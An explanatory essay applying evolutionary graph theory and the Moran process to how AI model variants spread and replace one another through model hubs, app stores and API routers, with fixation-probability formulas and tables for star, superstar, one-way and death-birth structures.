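# Model hubs, app stores and API routers as replacement graphs for AI variants

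## AI models as a population that is copied and replaced

Model hubs, app stores and API routers stand between the developers of AI models and many of the people who use them. Through these services, a new model enters products, replaces an older one, and is later replaced itself. Biologists model processes of this kind with evolutionary graph theory, which dates from 2005. The theory treats a population, whether or not its members are alive, as a network of places that each hold one individual. It is used to calculate how likely a single newcomer is to take over the whole network. That probability depends on how much faster the newcomer multiplies, which places can send copies to which others, and whether removal comes before or after copying.

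### From the developer to the user

A trained language model is a set of files containing its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and the code and settings for running it. A model hub is a library of such files. The largest public hub, run by the company Hugging Face, holds over 3 million models, according to the company's *Hub documentation*. A developer uploads the files to a repository, a folder that keeps earlier versions, and usually adds a model card, a page describing the model's uses, limits and biases. Other people can then download the model or use it through a hosting company. Some train it further on their own data and upload the result as a new model.

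An app store, such as Apple's App Store or Google Play, lists finished programs. Hugging Face also has a section for demonstrations, called Spaces, with some 2 million AI apps. A software company builds an app, picks a model for it and submits the app to the store, where users install it. The model typically runs on a server, and the app sends it the user's words over the internet. The app's maker, not the user, chooses the model and can change it overnight without the user noticing.

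Most users don't see API routers. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program sends requests to another, and a router puts a single API in front of many models. The *Quickstart* from OpenRouter, a company that runs such a router, describes one address that reaches hundreds of models. An app's programmer writes the model's name into the request, so switching to a rival model can mean changing one line of code.

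A request to OpenRouter's single address involves two separate choices: which model answers, and which of the companies hosting that model runs it. In late 2025, OpenRouter by default spread requests across hosts, favoring low prices and taking recent outages into account. The choice of host can change what the user gets, because some hosts run compressed copies of an open model, and these may do worse on some prompts.

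Customers can also let OpenRouter's Auto Router choose the model. It first removes every model that the customer's settings forbid. A fast decision model then rates the request on eleven points, including the kind of task, its difficulty and whether speed matters. The router uses that rating, live prices and benchmark results to pick a model, then passes the request to a host. It tends not to switch models in the middle of a conversation, because a new model would have to process the earlier text again, which costs money. This gives the current model a small advantage over an equally good alternative.

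An app's maker can name a model family, a middle course between naming an exact version and leaving the choice to the router. OpenRouter's *Latest Model Resolution* gives the example of Claude Opus, a line of models from the developer Anthropic. An app set to use the latest Opus runs on whichever Opus is newest, so its maker does not have to change the code when Anthropic releases another.

### Variation, inheritance and differential copying

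Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, their differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. The population changes as long as all three hold. The principles don't require genes, so cultural inheritance would also satisfy them.

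A single family of models on Hugging Face illustrates all three. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct descendants in the snapshot that Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed. Five were fine-tunes, versions with further training, and thirteen were quantizations, copies with the weights rounded off to save memory. That is variation. All eighteen started from IBM's weights, which is inheritance in about as literal a form as one could ask for. And only two of them, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, which is differential copying. (Two out of eighteen is no proof that those two were better at anything. Luck alone would leave many of the eighteen childless, and much of the mathematics below is about telling luck from merit.)

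Here, a *variant* is any distinct version of a model: a new release, a fine-tune, a compressed copy, or the same weights under a different system prompt (the standing instructions an app's maker puts before the user's words). A *lineage* is a model and everything that descends from it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly matches evolutionary terms to AI development, pairing offspring with modified models or agents, and reproductive success with evaluation-guided choice among candidates. Its table also includes Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what a parent acquired during its life. This is ordinary practice in AI development, since a later model can start from improvements that an earlier one learned.

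The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects many of the problems philosophers have found with Lewontin's list of principles. Two matter here, and the first is that the principles don't specify what counts as a single population. A tiny model inside a phone keyboard and a large one that writes software are both AI models, but they hardly compete for the same place.

The other comes from the philosopher Samir Okasha. A trait can help its bearers multiply, and pass on average from parent to offspring, yet still fail to spread if the parents with many offspring are the ones whose offspring don't inherit it. Suppose that developers fine-tune models more often when those models refuse dangerous requests. If the refusing models that are fine-tuned most lose their refusals in the process, and only the rarely fine-tuned ones pass them on, then refusing would look both successful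 and heritable without becoming more common. Okasha therefore requires a positive covariance between how many offspring a parent has and how strongly those offspring show the trait on average. This is the better test of which traits of AI models will spread, and it requires data on a model's descendants as well as its download counts.

Researchers can count copies and removals of AI systems without settling the disputed question of whether these systems evolve in the full biological sense.

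### Slots and the replacement graph

Lewontin thought that selection could happen without scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other. A model hub resembles the broth because uploading one model doesn't remove another. Hugging Face grew from the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues counted to over 3 million by December 2026.

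An app has one default model at a time, so a new model can become the default only by replacing the current one. A *slot* is a position that only one model can occupy at a time. The theory in this field concerns populations of fixed size, so it applies to slots but hardly to the number of files on a hub.

A *replacement graph* is a network of slots, with an arrow from one slot to another wherever the model in the first can be copied into the second. Each arrow has a number for how often that happens. For example, a copy moves along an arrow when a software firm notices that a competitor's coding tool does well with a certain model and adopts the same model. Some arrows run only one way. Forty apps that request the latest Opus all get whichever model Anthropic assigns to that name, but no copies go back from the apps. In the simplest graph, every slot can send copies to every other slot equally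 often. Biologists call such a population well mixed, and it is the baseline for all comparisons.

*Relative fitness*, written r, is the rate at which a new variant is copied divided by the rate for the established one. If the established variant spreads to 100 further slots in a month and the new one, starting from as many slots, spreads to 110, then r is 1.1. Fitness depends on how fast a variant reproduces as well as how many offspring it leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a case from Peter Godfrey-Smith in which two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, but one reproduces twice as fast and so becomes more common. Relative fitness doesn't measure quality, since a model can have an r above 1 because of its low price or its habit of flattering users.

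### One step of the Moran process

The Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, is the standard model of such a population. Take 100 slots, of which 99 hold the established model and one holds a newcomer with r = 1.1. EvoLudo's *Spatial Moran process* divides each step into three parts:

1. Draw one slot to be copied, with odds in proportion to fitness. The 99 incumbents have weight 1 each and the newcomer has 1.1, so the newcomer's chance is 1.1 in 100.1, or about 1.1%.
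2. Draw one of that slot's neighbours to be emptied, at random. In a well-mixed population every other slot is a neighbour.
3. Put the copy into the emptied slot.

The newcomer gains a slot if the first draw falls on it, which happens in about 1.1% of steps. It disappears if the first draw falls on an incumbent and the second on the newcomer, which happens in about 1.0% of steps. In the remaining 98%, an incumbent replaces an incumbent and nothing changes. So when a change does happen, the newcomer's 10% advantage gives it only a 52% chance of gaining a slot and a 48% chance of disappearing.

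The steps repeat until one type fills every slot. The *fixation probability* is the chance that a single new variant ends up doing so. The calculation is short, because in a well-mixed population the chance of losing a slot divided by the chance of gaining one is 1/r at every stage, however many slots the newcomer already holds. Putting this ratio into the general formula that Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics*, use for processes of this type gives, for N slots,

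fixation probability = 1 / (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)).

The denominator is a geometric series, and summing it yields the form in which *Faster Monte-Carlo Algorithms for Fixation Probability of the Moran Process* (2017) and most other works state the result:

fixation probability = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^(−N)).

At r = 1 the second form is zero divided by zero, but the first form has N terms of 1 in the denominator and gives 1/N. For 100 slots and r = 1.1, the numerator in the second form is 0.0909 and the denominator is within 0.01% of 1, so the result is about 9.1%. The table adds a smaller and a larger population.

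| Slots | r = 0.95 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9% | 10% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

A new variant with a 10% advantage among 100 slots still fails more than nine times in ten, nearly always because it dies out while it is rare. The number of slots hardly changes the chances of a better variant, but it greatly changes those of a worse one. A variant that copies 5% more slowly than the incumbent has almost the same chance among ten slots as one that copies equally fast, but almost none among a thousand. Inferior models can therefore win quite often in a market where only ten defaults matter, rather than a thousand.

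When r is exactly 1, every change is due to chance, which biologists call *neutral drift*. Drift can still make one lineage common. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) followed populations of AI agents in which each new agent inherits a slightly altered prompt from an existing one. In the neutral condition, which had no market pressures, the most successful founder's lineage made up 32% of the final agents on average. An observer who saw only the final shares could easily have concluded that this lineage was better than the others.

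*Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory* notes that fixation probability determines the rate of evolution when new variants are rare. If each of N slots produces a new variant at rate u, takeovers happen at a rate of N times u times the fixation probability. For neutral variants the fixation probability is 1/N, so the rate is u whatever the size of the population. Among 100 slots, variants with r = 1.1 take over about nine times as often as neutral variants that arise equally often, and variants with r = 0.95 take over about one-thirtieth as often.

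### When the graph changes the odds

These figures are all for the well-mixed population, and the same newcomer may have better or worse odds on another graph. Hindersin and Traulsen define an *amplifier of selection* as a graph that gives fitter variants a higher fixation probability than a well-mixed population does, and less fit variants a lower one. A *suppressor of selection* reverses both. A network of 100 slots that raised the 9.1% to 15% and lowered the 0.03% would be an amplifier. One that cut the 9.1% to 4% and raised the slower variant's 0.03% to 0.5% would be a suppressor, and luck and starting position would count for more there. Some graphs are neither, because they lower the chances of both fitter and less fit newcomers.

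No published study appears to have fitted a replacement graph to the distribution of AI models. The closest real data are the family trees built by Laufer and colleagues. These record which model was derived from which, but fitting a replacement graph requires data on which model replaced which, and where.

Other studies model how variants replace one another, but not the hubs and stores that distribute them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) runs a true Moran process, but with only twelve individuals, and the competing variants are agents' attitudes (aggressive, cooperative or neutral). *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer because its 512 simulated users copy more successful peers' choices of both model and attitude. However, those users meet in randomly sampled groups, with no hub or store between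 them. With a low, steady rate of random changes, that population never reached fixation and kept fluctuating around a favoured mixture, which may well be more realistic for a market where new models arrive all the time.

In purely theoretical work, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) covers AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which lineages receive computing power. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, asks how competition between lineages affects a model's internal picture of the world. Neither argument involves the channels through which models reach users.

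Anyone applying the theory to hubs, stores and routers therefore has to combine it with records collected for other purposes. Three questions remain open.

A variant's odds of spreading depend on the shape of the network. Copies may pass back and forth between a centre and many outer slots, climb through layers that narrow to a single point, or flow outward from one source that takes nothing back. Download and usage records should indicate which of these shapes distribution resembles.

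The order of events also matters. In the steps above, an individual was copied first and the copy then replaced another, an order known as birth-death updating. When a developer retires a model, the slot falls empty first and candidates then compete to fill it, which is known as death-birth updating. Hindersin and Traulsen found that changing only this order turned almost all the small random networks they tested from amplifiers into suppressors.

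An amplifier favours any model trait that raises r. If users and app makers copy models for their reliability, a stronger amplifier leads to more reliable models, but it spreads a habit of keeping people talking just as efficiently if that is why they copy them. A model with a safety feature that slows copying even slightly is in the same position as the variant with r = 0.95.

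## What theory says about stars, funnels and one-way distribution

On many networks, a newcomer has the same chance of taking over as in a well-mixed population. In the Moran process with birth-death updating, this holds on any graph where each slot receives copies as often as it sends them. Jamieson-Lane and Hauert (2013) call such a graph a circulation in *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised*. For example, if 100 apps form a ring and each can pass its model to the app on either side, a newcomer with r = 1.1 takes over 9.1% of the time, the same as if every app could copy to every other.

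A graph can therefore change the odds only if some slots lose their occupants more often than others. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) defines a slot's temperature as the rate at which its neighbours overwrite it when all variants copy equally fast. Stars and one-way networks both have very uneven temperatures, but they change the odds in opposite directions.

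### Why fitness counts twice on a star

In a star with one centre and 99 outer slots, each outer slot's only neighbour is the centre, so every copy it makes lands there. The centre divides its copies among all 99 outer slots. The centre's temperature is 99, and each outer slot's is 1/99. When all variants copy equally fast, a copy overwrites the centre in nearly every step, but overwrites any given outer slot only about once in 9,900 steps.

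Now put a newcomer with r = 1.1 in one of the outer slots and give the other 99 slots to the incumbent.

1. The newcomer copies itself into the centre in about 1.1% of steps. The danger to its own slot is much smaller. The draw has to fall on the centre, and the centre's copy then has to hit that one slot out of 99, which happens in about 0.01% of steps. On average, the newcomer captures the centre 109 times before it loses its own slot.
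2. Each capture is brief. The 98 incumbents in the other outer slots all copy into the centre too, and one of them usually overwrites the newcomer there at the very next step. Only 1.1% of captures last long enough for the newcomer to get from the centre into a second outer slot.
3. So 109 captures, at 1.1% each, yield about 1.2 new outer slots for every one lost. In the well-mixed population the figure is 1.1.

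A variant's relative fitness, r, enters this calculation in two places. A fitter variant is more likely to capture the centre, and once there it is more likely to copy itself outward before an incumbent evicts it. For a star with n outer slots, Broom and Rychtář (2008), in *An analysis of the fixation probability of a mutant on special classes*, give the first probability as nr/(nr + 1) and the second as r/(r + n). The odds of gaining a second outer slot before losing the first are therefore r² × n/(n + r) to 1, or very nearly r² to 1 when n is large.

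A variant of fitness r on a large star thus does about as well as a variant of fitness r² in a well-mixed population:

fixation probability ≈ (1 − 1/r²) / (1 − r^(−2N)).

For N = 100 and r = 1.1 this gives 17.4%. Broom and Rychtář also solved the star exactly. Writing q for (n + r) / (r(nr + 1)), they found

fixation probability = [n²r/(nr + 1) + r/(n + r)] / ((n + 1) × [1 + n/(n + r) × (q + q² + … + q^(n−1))]).

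With 100 slots, the exact fixation probability is 17.0% on a star and 9.1% in a well-mixed population. A star also makes slower variants less likely to take over. A variant with r = 0.95 takes over a well-mixed population of 100 about once in 3,200 attempts, and a star of the same size about once in 220,000. Svoboda and colleagues note that for very small advantages, a large star roughly doubles the fixation probability.

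Small stars amplify selection much less. With ten slots, the exact formula gives an 18.2% chance of taking over for a variant with r = 1.1, compared with 14.8% in a well-mixed population. For a variant with r = 0.95, the star lowers the chance only from 7.9% to 6.7%, so a star of ten defaults would do little to keep inferior models out.

*Asymptotic expression for the fixation probability of a mutant in star graphs* (Chalub, 2014) corrects a flaw in the approximation. The approximation is practically exact for faster variants, but it understates the chances of slower ones, by about a tenth at r = 0.95 and by more than a third at r = 0.8 on a star with 1,000 outer slots. Those chances are so close to zero that the error hardly matters in practice.

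A more serious drawback is that takeover is slow. An outer slot can change only when the centre makes a copy, which is about one step in a hundred here. In the other steps, an outer slot overwrites the centre. According to *Fast and strong amplifiers of natural selection*, the time a better variant needs to take over grows as log N in a well-mixed population and as N log N on a star, so larger stars fall further behind. The formulas assume that no third variant appears in the meantime, but in a market with several new models a month, a slow takeover may well never finish.

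The doubling also requires copying to happen before removal. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Dew and Overton, 2025) explains that the star becomes a suppressor of selection under death-birth updating, where removal happens first.

### Funnels, superstars and a corrected proof

If one bottleneck squares the advantage, several in a row might raise it to a higher power, as Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Martin Nowak claimed in the 2005 *Nature* paper that founded evolutionary graph theory. One of their designs is the funnel. With three layers, many slots copy into a smaller middle layer, which copies into a single slot at the tip, which copies back to the many. A variant has to copy itself three times to win another slot in the wide layer, and its fitness should count each time. An advantage of 1.1 would act like 1.1³, or 1.33, and the fixation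 probability in a very large funnel would be about 25%.

Their other design, the superstar, has a centre surrounded by branches. Each branch has a large reservoir of slots that all copy into the first slot of a one-way chain. The chain leads to the centre, which copies to every reservoir slot in every branch. If the chain has H slots, a variant needs k = H + 2 copying steps to get from one reservoir slot to another. The 2005 paper stated that a variant with fitness r on a large superstar acts as if its fitness were r to the power k. With long enough chains, any better variant would then be practically certain to succeed, however slight its advantage, and any worse one would be practically certain to fail.

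Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues (2012) showed in *On the fixation probability of superstars* that the exact formula is wrong, because for k = 5 the fixation probability can't rise as fast with r as the formula requires. For r = 2 the formula gives 96.9%, which is above their upper bound of 95.5%. Simulations on graphs of around 40,000 slots didn't support the formula either. Díaz and colleagues still thought the qualitative claim, that fixation becomes certain as k grows, was probably correct.

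Jamieson-Lane and Hauert found the mistake in the original proof, which Hauert had co-written. The proof treated neighbouring slots in a chain as independent, but a newcomer travels down the chain as a cluster, which the two call a train. When a variant in the middle of a train makes a copy, the copy overwrites another member of the same train, so the variant gains nothing. Only the front of the train can advance, while incumbents overwrite the back. The front moves r times as often as the back, so a better variant's trains lengthen on average. This lengthening is roughly proportional to the length of the chain, whereas the original proof multiplied the advantage by r at each slot.

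The corrected odds of gaining a second reservoir slot before losing the first are r⁴ × T to 1, where T is the average length of a train when it reaches the end of the chain, counting trains that die out as zero. T lies between (H − 1)(1 − 1/r)² and H. Since T grows without limit as chains get longer, superstars can still make success arbitrarily close to certain, and Díaz and colleagues' hunch was right. With chains of two slots, T is 1 and the original formula holds.

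The correction makes a large difference when the advantage is small. For r = 1.1, the original formula gives a fixation probability of 99% with chains of 47 slots. The corrected lower bound guarantees 99% only with chains of about 8,300 slots, and both the size of each reservoir and the number of branches must be much larger than that. *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2015) shows that, whatever the chain length, the chance of failure on a superstar with n slots is at least a constant divided by the cube root of n log n. Going from a thousand slots to a million lowers this minimum by a factor of only about 13.

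The result also depends on whether fitness affects copying or survival. Jamieson-Lane and Hauert considered a version in which every variant copies equally often, but a fitter one is less likely to be the neighbour that gets overwritten. A model that users rarely recommend but are reluctant to give up would have this kind of fitness. Most slots in a superstar have only one neighbour to copy to, so fitness has no effect there. It matters only when the centre picks a target, and a fitter variant's odds of taking over fall back to about those in a well-mixed population. They call the superstar's amplification fragile and suggest that this may be why nobody has reported such a structure in nature. The ordinary star, with its single bottleneck, is the more plausible model for a software market.

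### One-way distribution

In all the graphs so far, copies can get from any slot to any other. Suppose instead that one slot, the source, sends copies but never receives any, and that every other slot gets its copies from the source, directly or through other slots. The forty apps that request the latest Opus form a network of this kind.

Nothing can overwrite a new variant that arises at the source. The source keeps sending out copies of it, the incumbents downstream have no lasting supply, and the new variant eventually fills every slot. If the variant arises anywhere else, the source keeps sending out the incumbent. The variant may spread downstream and hold a large share for a long time, but it can never reach the source, so it can never fill every slot. The fixation probability is therefore exactly 1/N when all N slots are equally likely to produce the new variant.

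In this result, fitness affects how long the process takes but not which variant wins. A variant that starts at the source is certain to win even if it copies at half the incumbent's speed, and one that starts in any other slot is certain to fail even if it copies ten times as fast. In Jamieson-Lane and Hauert's account, structures like this occur where faithful copying is vital, for instance in tissues that keep cancer from evolving. They protect against faster-growing variants because growing faster doesn't improve a variant's chance of taking over.

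With two or more sources, no variant can take over. A variant that arises at a source can never disappear, but it can never displace what the other sources send out, so Hindersin and Traulsen give the fixation probability on such a graph as zero. Two developers who each supply their own model and never adopt the other's would share the market indefinitely, though the theory does not determine their shares.

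A less extreme case is a small group of slots that copy from one another and supply all the others. Hindersin and Traulsen point out that a variant that takes over this upstream group will take over the whole graph. Suppose five of 100 slots form a well-mixed upstream group and the other 95 only receive. A newcomer has a 5% chance of arising in the group, and with r = 1.1 it then has a 24% chance of taking over the group, so its overall chance of taking over the graph is 1.2%. With r = 0.95, the overall chance is 0.9%. Selection still operates, but it has very little effect in a group of five slots.

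The table compares these structures for 100 slots, with new variants arising in a random slot.

| Structure | r = 0.95 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 0.03% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Star | 0.0005% | 1% | 17.0% (17.4% by the r² formula) |
| Five upstream slots supplying 95 others | 0.9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| One-way, single source | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One-way, several sources | 0% | 0% | 0% |

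A star and a one-way network with the same number of slots differ by a factor of 17 for a better variant, and by a factor of about 2,000 in the other direction for a worse one. A diagram of either network would show a single hub with spokes, but copies can return to the hub only in the star.

The direction of links also matters on irregular networks. The small random networks that Hindersin and Traulsen found to be amplifiers had links running both ways. When they let links run in one direction only, they found some amplifiers but also many suppressors.

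### Where new variants arise

The star's 17.0% is an average over all starting slots. Under Broom and Rychtář's equations, a newcomer with r = 1.1 has a 17.2% chance of taking over if it starts in an outer slot, but only 0.19% if it starts in the centre, where an incumbent will almost certainly overwrite it at the next step. The average is high because 99 of the 100 slots are outer ones and the calculation assumes that a newcomer is equally likely to appear in any slot.

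That assumption suits variants that arise independently of copying, such as a fine-tune that an app's programmer makes of a model already in use. Other variants arise during copying. For example, a company might adopt a rival's model and alter its system prompt on the same day. Pavlogiannis, Tkadlec and colleagues (2018) call these two cases uniform and temperature initialization in *Construction of arbitrarily strong amplifiers of natural selection using evolutionary graph theory*. Under temperature initialization, new variants appear where copies land, in proportion to each slot's temperature. On a star of 100 slots, 99% of new variants appear in the centre.

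The star's advantage then disappears. The average fixation probability for r = 1.1 falls from 17.0% to about 0.36%. That is less than a variant with no advantage would have in a well-mixed population, and it tends to zero as the star grows. Adlam, Chatterjee and Nowak had already shown in *Amplifiers of selection* (2015) that the star doesn't amplify selection for variants that arise through reproduction.

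Neutral variants, however, do even worse under these conditions. Their chance of taking over the same star is about 0.02%, so a variant with r = 1.1 is about 18 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, compared with nine times in a well-mixed population. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2021), in *Fixation probabilities in graph-structured populations under weak selection*, therefore distinguish between raising the number of better variants that take over and raising that number relative to neutral variants. They examined all 11.7 million connected networks of ten slots, assuming that variants arise in new copies and differ only slightly in fitness. In 99.6% of these networks, selection was weaker in the first sense and stronger in the second. The star showed both effects most strongly at every network size up to ten.

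The first meaning matters for predicting how soon better models will replace today's. The second matters for judging whether models win through merit or luck, and in that sense selection on a star is strong wherever its variants come from.

Pavlogiannis and colleagues also showed how to restore amplification in the first sense by adjusting how often each link carries a copy and adding self-loops. A self-loop slows a slot down by letting a copy replace its own parent, which changes nothing. With suitable settings, almost any connected network can be made to favour better variants as strongly as one likes, for variants of both origins. The network needs a small hub, with the remaining slots in branches that mostly send copies towards it. A better variant spreads along its branch to the hub, invades the hub repeatedly until it holds all of it, and then takes over the other branches one at a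 time. Both the adjusted rates and the self-loops are necessary when variants arise in copying. Without self-loops, the fixation probability can't exceed 1 − 1/(r + 1) on any network, or 52% for r = 1.1.

Biologists and computer scientists designed these constructions with laboratory populations in mind, where an experimenter can set the flow between compartments. Nothing suggests that a market would arrive at such settings by accident.

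### Stars that send out more than they take in

In the ordinary star, each link carries 99 times as many copies inward as outward, because an outer slot sends every copy it makes to the centre, while the centre spreads its copies over 99 outer slots. This makes the star an odd model of a hub such as a publisher that supplies thousands of customers and seldom adopts anything from them, since most of the publisher's traffic flows outward.

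*Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (Abbara and Bitbol, 2023) models bacteria in flasks connected as a star, so each position holds a group of individuals instead of one. In each round, the bacteria in every flask first multiply, the fitter ones faster. A random sample from each flask then founds the next round, partly in the same flask and partly in connected ones. The model allows any ratio α of inward to outward flow along a link, and α is below 1 when the centre sends more than it receives.

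The outcome depends on how often individuals move between groups. If they move so rarely that a variant either takes over its group or dies out before the next migrant arrives, each group behaves like a single slot. The star then amplifies selection when α is above 1 and suppresses it when α is below 1. The ordinary star of evolutionary graph theory corresponds to α = D − 1, where D is the number of groups, so its migration is strongly inward. Even there, the amplification is weak and occurs only for variants with tiny advantages, about 0.1% for groups of 1,000.

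If individuals move often, no star amplifies. A star with balanced flow (α = 1) leaves the odds unchanged, and any imbalance lowers the chances of better variants. In simulations with five groups of 1,000 and α = 4, the star amplified when about one individual in a million moved outward per round, but suppressed when movement was more frequent. When movement is rare, a newcomer that has filled an outer group is more likely to send a copy to the centre than to receive an incumbent from it, which helps it keep the group. Frequent movement keeps all groups mixed, so newcomers lose this protection.

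A variant's starting position also matters a great deal here. When movement is frequent, a variant that starts in an outer group has α times the chance of one that starts in the centre. If the centre sends 100 times as much as it receives, a variant that starts there has 100 times the chance of one that starts in an outer group. On the ordinary star, a variant that starts in the centre has only about one-ninetieth the chance of one that starts outside it.

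Abbara and Bitbol's equations also yield the average over random starting points. For small advantages, the chance on a star of D groups, as a fraction of the well-mixed one, is

(1 + (D − 1)α)² / (D × (1 + (D − 1)α²)).

With 100 groups and an outward flow ten times the inward one, better variants keep about 60% of their well-mixed chances. With an outward flow 100 times the inward one, they keep about 4%. A moderate imbalance is therefore fairly harmless, and a large one does most of what strict one-way distribution would do. (The analysis of frequent movement covers advantageous variants only. It doesn't establish how much such a star would help a variant that copies slightly more slowly than the incumbent.)

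As the inward flow shrinks, the fraction approaches 1/D, because only variants that arise in the central group still have a real chance. Fitness made no difference in the one-way result for single slots, but it matters here because a variant has to outcompete the others in the central group before it can spread, and a fitter one is more likely to do so. A hub that chooses among many models before publishing one would still be selecting, but almost entirely among variants already inside it.

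## How the order of copying and retirement changes the result

The figures for the star so far assume birth-death updating, in which copying comes before removal. When a variant is retired, removal comes first and a copy then fills the vacancy. The order hardly matters in a well-mixed population, but on a star, fitness is effectively squared when copying comes first and has almost no effect when removal does.

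### The four update rules

An update rule sets the order of copying and removal and whether each depends on fitness. In *Categorizing update mechanisms for graph-structured metapopulations*, Yagoobi, Sharma and Traulsen (2023) write each rule as two letters in the order of the events, b for birth (copying) and d for death (removal), and capitalize the letter if the event depends on fitness. The first event can happen in any slot of the population, while the second involves only that slot's neighbours. Of the eight possible rules, two ignore fitness, two apply it to both events, and the four usual ones apply it to just one.

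The last two columns of the table give the chance that a newcomer starting in a random slot takes over a star of 100 slots. They follow from the transition probabilities derived for all four rules in *Evolutionary Games on Star Graphs Under Various Updating Rules* (Hadjichrysanthou, Broom and Rychtář, 2011).

| Rule | First event | Second event | r = 0.95 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bd | A variant makes a copy, fitter ones more often | The copy replaces a random neighbour | 0.0005% | 17.0% |
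| bD | A random variant makes a copy | The copy replaces a neighbour, less fit ones more often | 0.03% | 8.9% |
| dB | A random slot falls empty | A neighbour fills it, fitter ones more often | 0.95% | 1.1% |
| Db | A slot falls empty, those with less fit occupants more often | A random neighbour fills it | 0.93% | 1.1% |

In a well-mixed population of 100 slots, a variant's chance of taking over is about 9% for r = 1.1 and 0.03% for r = 0.95 under all four rules. On the star, if copying comes first, a variant that copies faster gets the full benefit of the star, while one that only resists replacement gets none. If removal comes first, the star removes most of the advantage for both kinds of variant.

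Death-birth (dB) updating is the natural model of a retirement. It can also describe a routine review, since Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues note that the rule is the same if a random individual reconsiders its choice and copies a neighbour, with fitter neighbours copied more often. However, the current model can't keep its slot in such a review. Hindersin and Traulsen mention a variation, imitation updating, in which the current model competes with the neighbours' models for the slot. An app maker who compares the current model with its rivals every quarter is closer to imitation updating than to dB.

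### Why the star suppresses selection when removal comes first

Under death-birth updating, all slots fall empty equally often. On a star with 99 outer slots, an outer slot therefore falls empty in 99 steps out of 100. Its only neighbour is the centre, so the centre's model fills it without competition, however unfit that model is. Fitness matters only in the remaining step, when the centre falls empty and the models in the outer slots compete to fill it.

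Now put a newcomer with r = 1.1 in one of the outer slots.

1. Its own slot and the centre are equally likely to fall empty first. If its own slot goes first, the centre refills it with the incumbent and the newcomer is gone.
2. If the centre goes first, the newcomer competes with 98 incumbents and wins 1.1% of the time. If it loses, it still has its own slot and the race starts again. Overall, it captures the centre before losing its slot in 1.1% of cases.
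3. Once in the centre, it stays there for 100 steps on average and fills every outer slot that opens in the meantime. By the time the centre next falls empty, about half of the outer slots hold the newcomer. Capturing the centre therefore gives it a 53% chance of taking over the whole star.

When removal comes first, a variant's chance of taking over depends almost entirely on where it starts. With r = 1.1, it has a 52% chance from the centre and a 0.6% chance from an outer slot. With r = 0.95, the chances are 49% and 0.5%. Under birth-death updating, the centre was by far the worse place to start. *Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes* (2020) makes the same contrast for large stars in general. The centre's occupant greatly affects the outcome when removal comes first, but hardly affects it when copying comes first, because the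 outer slots then overwrite the centre so often.

For the average over all starting slots, Allen, Sample and colleagues (2019), in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating*, give the exact formula

fixation probability = ((N − 1)r + 1) / (N(r + 1)) × (1/N + r/(N + 2r − 2)).

On a large star, a variant with relative fitness r has a very nearly r/N chance of taking over, where N is the number of slots. A neutral variant's chance is 1/N, so a 10% fitness advantage raises the chance by just 10%. In a well-mixed population of 100 slots, the same advantage raises it about ninefold. The gap widens as the number of slots grows. With 10,000 slots, a variant with r = 1.1 takes over 0.011% of the time on a star and about 9% of the time in a well-mixed population. Variants less fit than neutral do better on the star. With 100 slots, a variant with r = 0.95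 takes over about thirty times as often on the star as in a well-mixed population.

Under death-birth updating, it no longer matters whether variants arise in new copies or independently of copying. Every slot gets a new copy equally often, so both kinds of variant start in a random slot and have the same odds of taking over.

### Random networks and the exceptions

The star is typical. Hindersin and Traulsen found the reversal on small random networks by calculating results for up to 14 slots, at five values of r between 0.75 and 1.75. They found no amplifiers among the larger networks they tested under death-birth updating, whether the links ran in one direction or both.

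They found one network that fits neither category, a ring of 100 apps. The ring doesn't change a variant's chance of taking over when copying comes first, but when removal comes first it lowers the chance for a variant with r = 1.1 from 9.0% to 8.7%, and lowers the chances of slower variants too. Allen and colleagues call such a network a *reducer of fixation* because it favours whatever is already there.

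*Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* (Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2019) showed that no network can do much better. Even an overwhelmingly superior variant dies out if its slot empties before it has made a copy. If it has k neighbours, the chance that its slot empties before any of theirs is 1/(k + 1), which is one half in the outer slots of a star. A refined version of this argument limits the fixation probability to 1 − 1/(r + 1), which is 52% for r = 1.1. Any network that lacks some of the possible links also stops amplifying once r is large enough, at the latest when r exceeds 2N². Neither limit holds under birth-death updating.

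Within these limits a few amplifiers do exist. Allen and colleagues' *Fan* consists of a hub and many pairs of slots. The two partners in a pair mostly copy to each other and very rarely exchange copies with the hub. A newcomer first has to win its own pair, where fitness is useless. Whichever partner falls empty first, the other fills the gap, so the newcomer wins half the time. After that, the pairs compete through the hub, and fitness counts three times:

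- When the hub falls empty, a pair that holds the newcomer is r times as likely to fill it as a pair of incumbents.
- A newcomer in the hub is r times as likely to get into a pair of incumbents as another incumbent would be.
- An incumbent in the hub is only 1/r times as likely to get into a pair that holds the newcomer.

With very many pairs, the result is

fixation probability = (1 − 1/r³) / 2.

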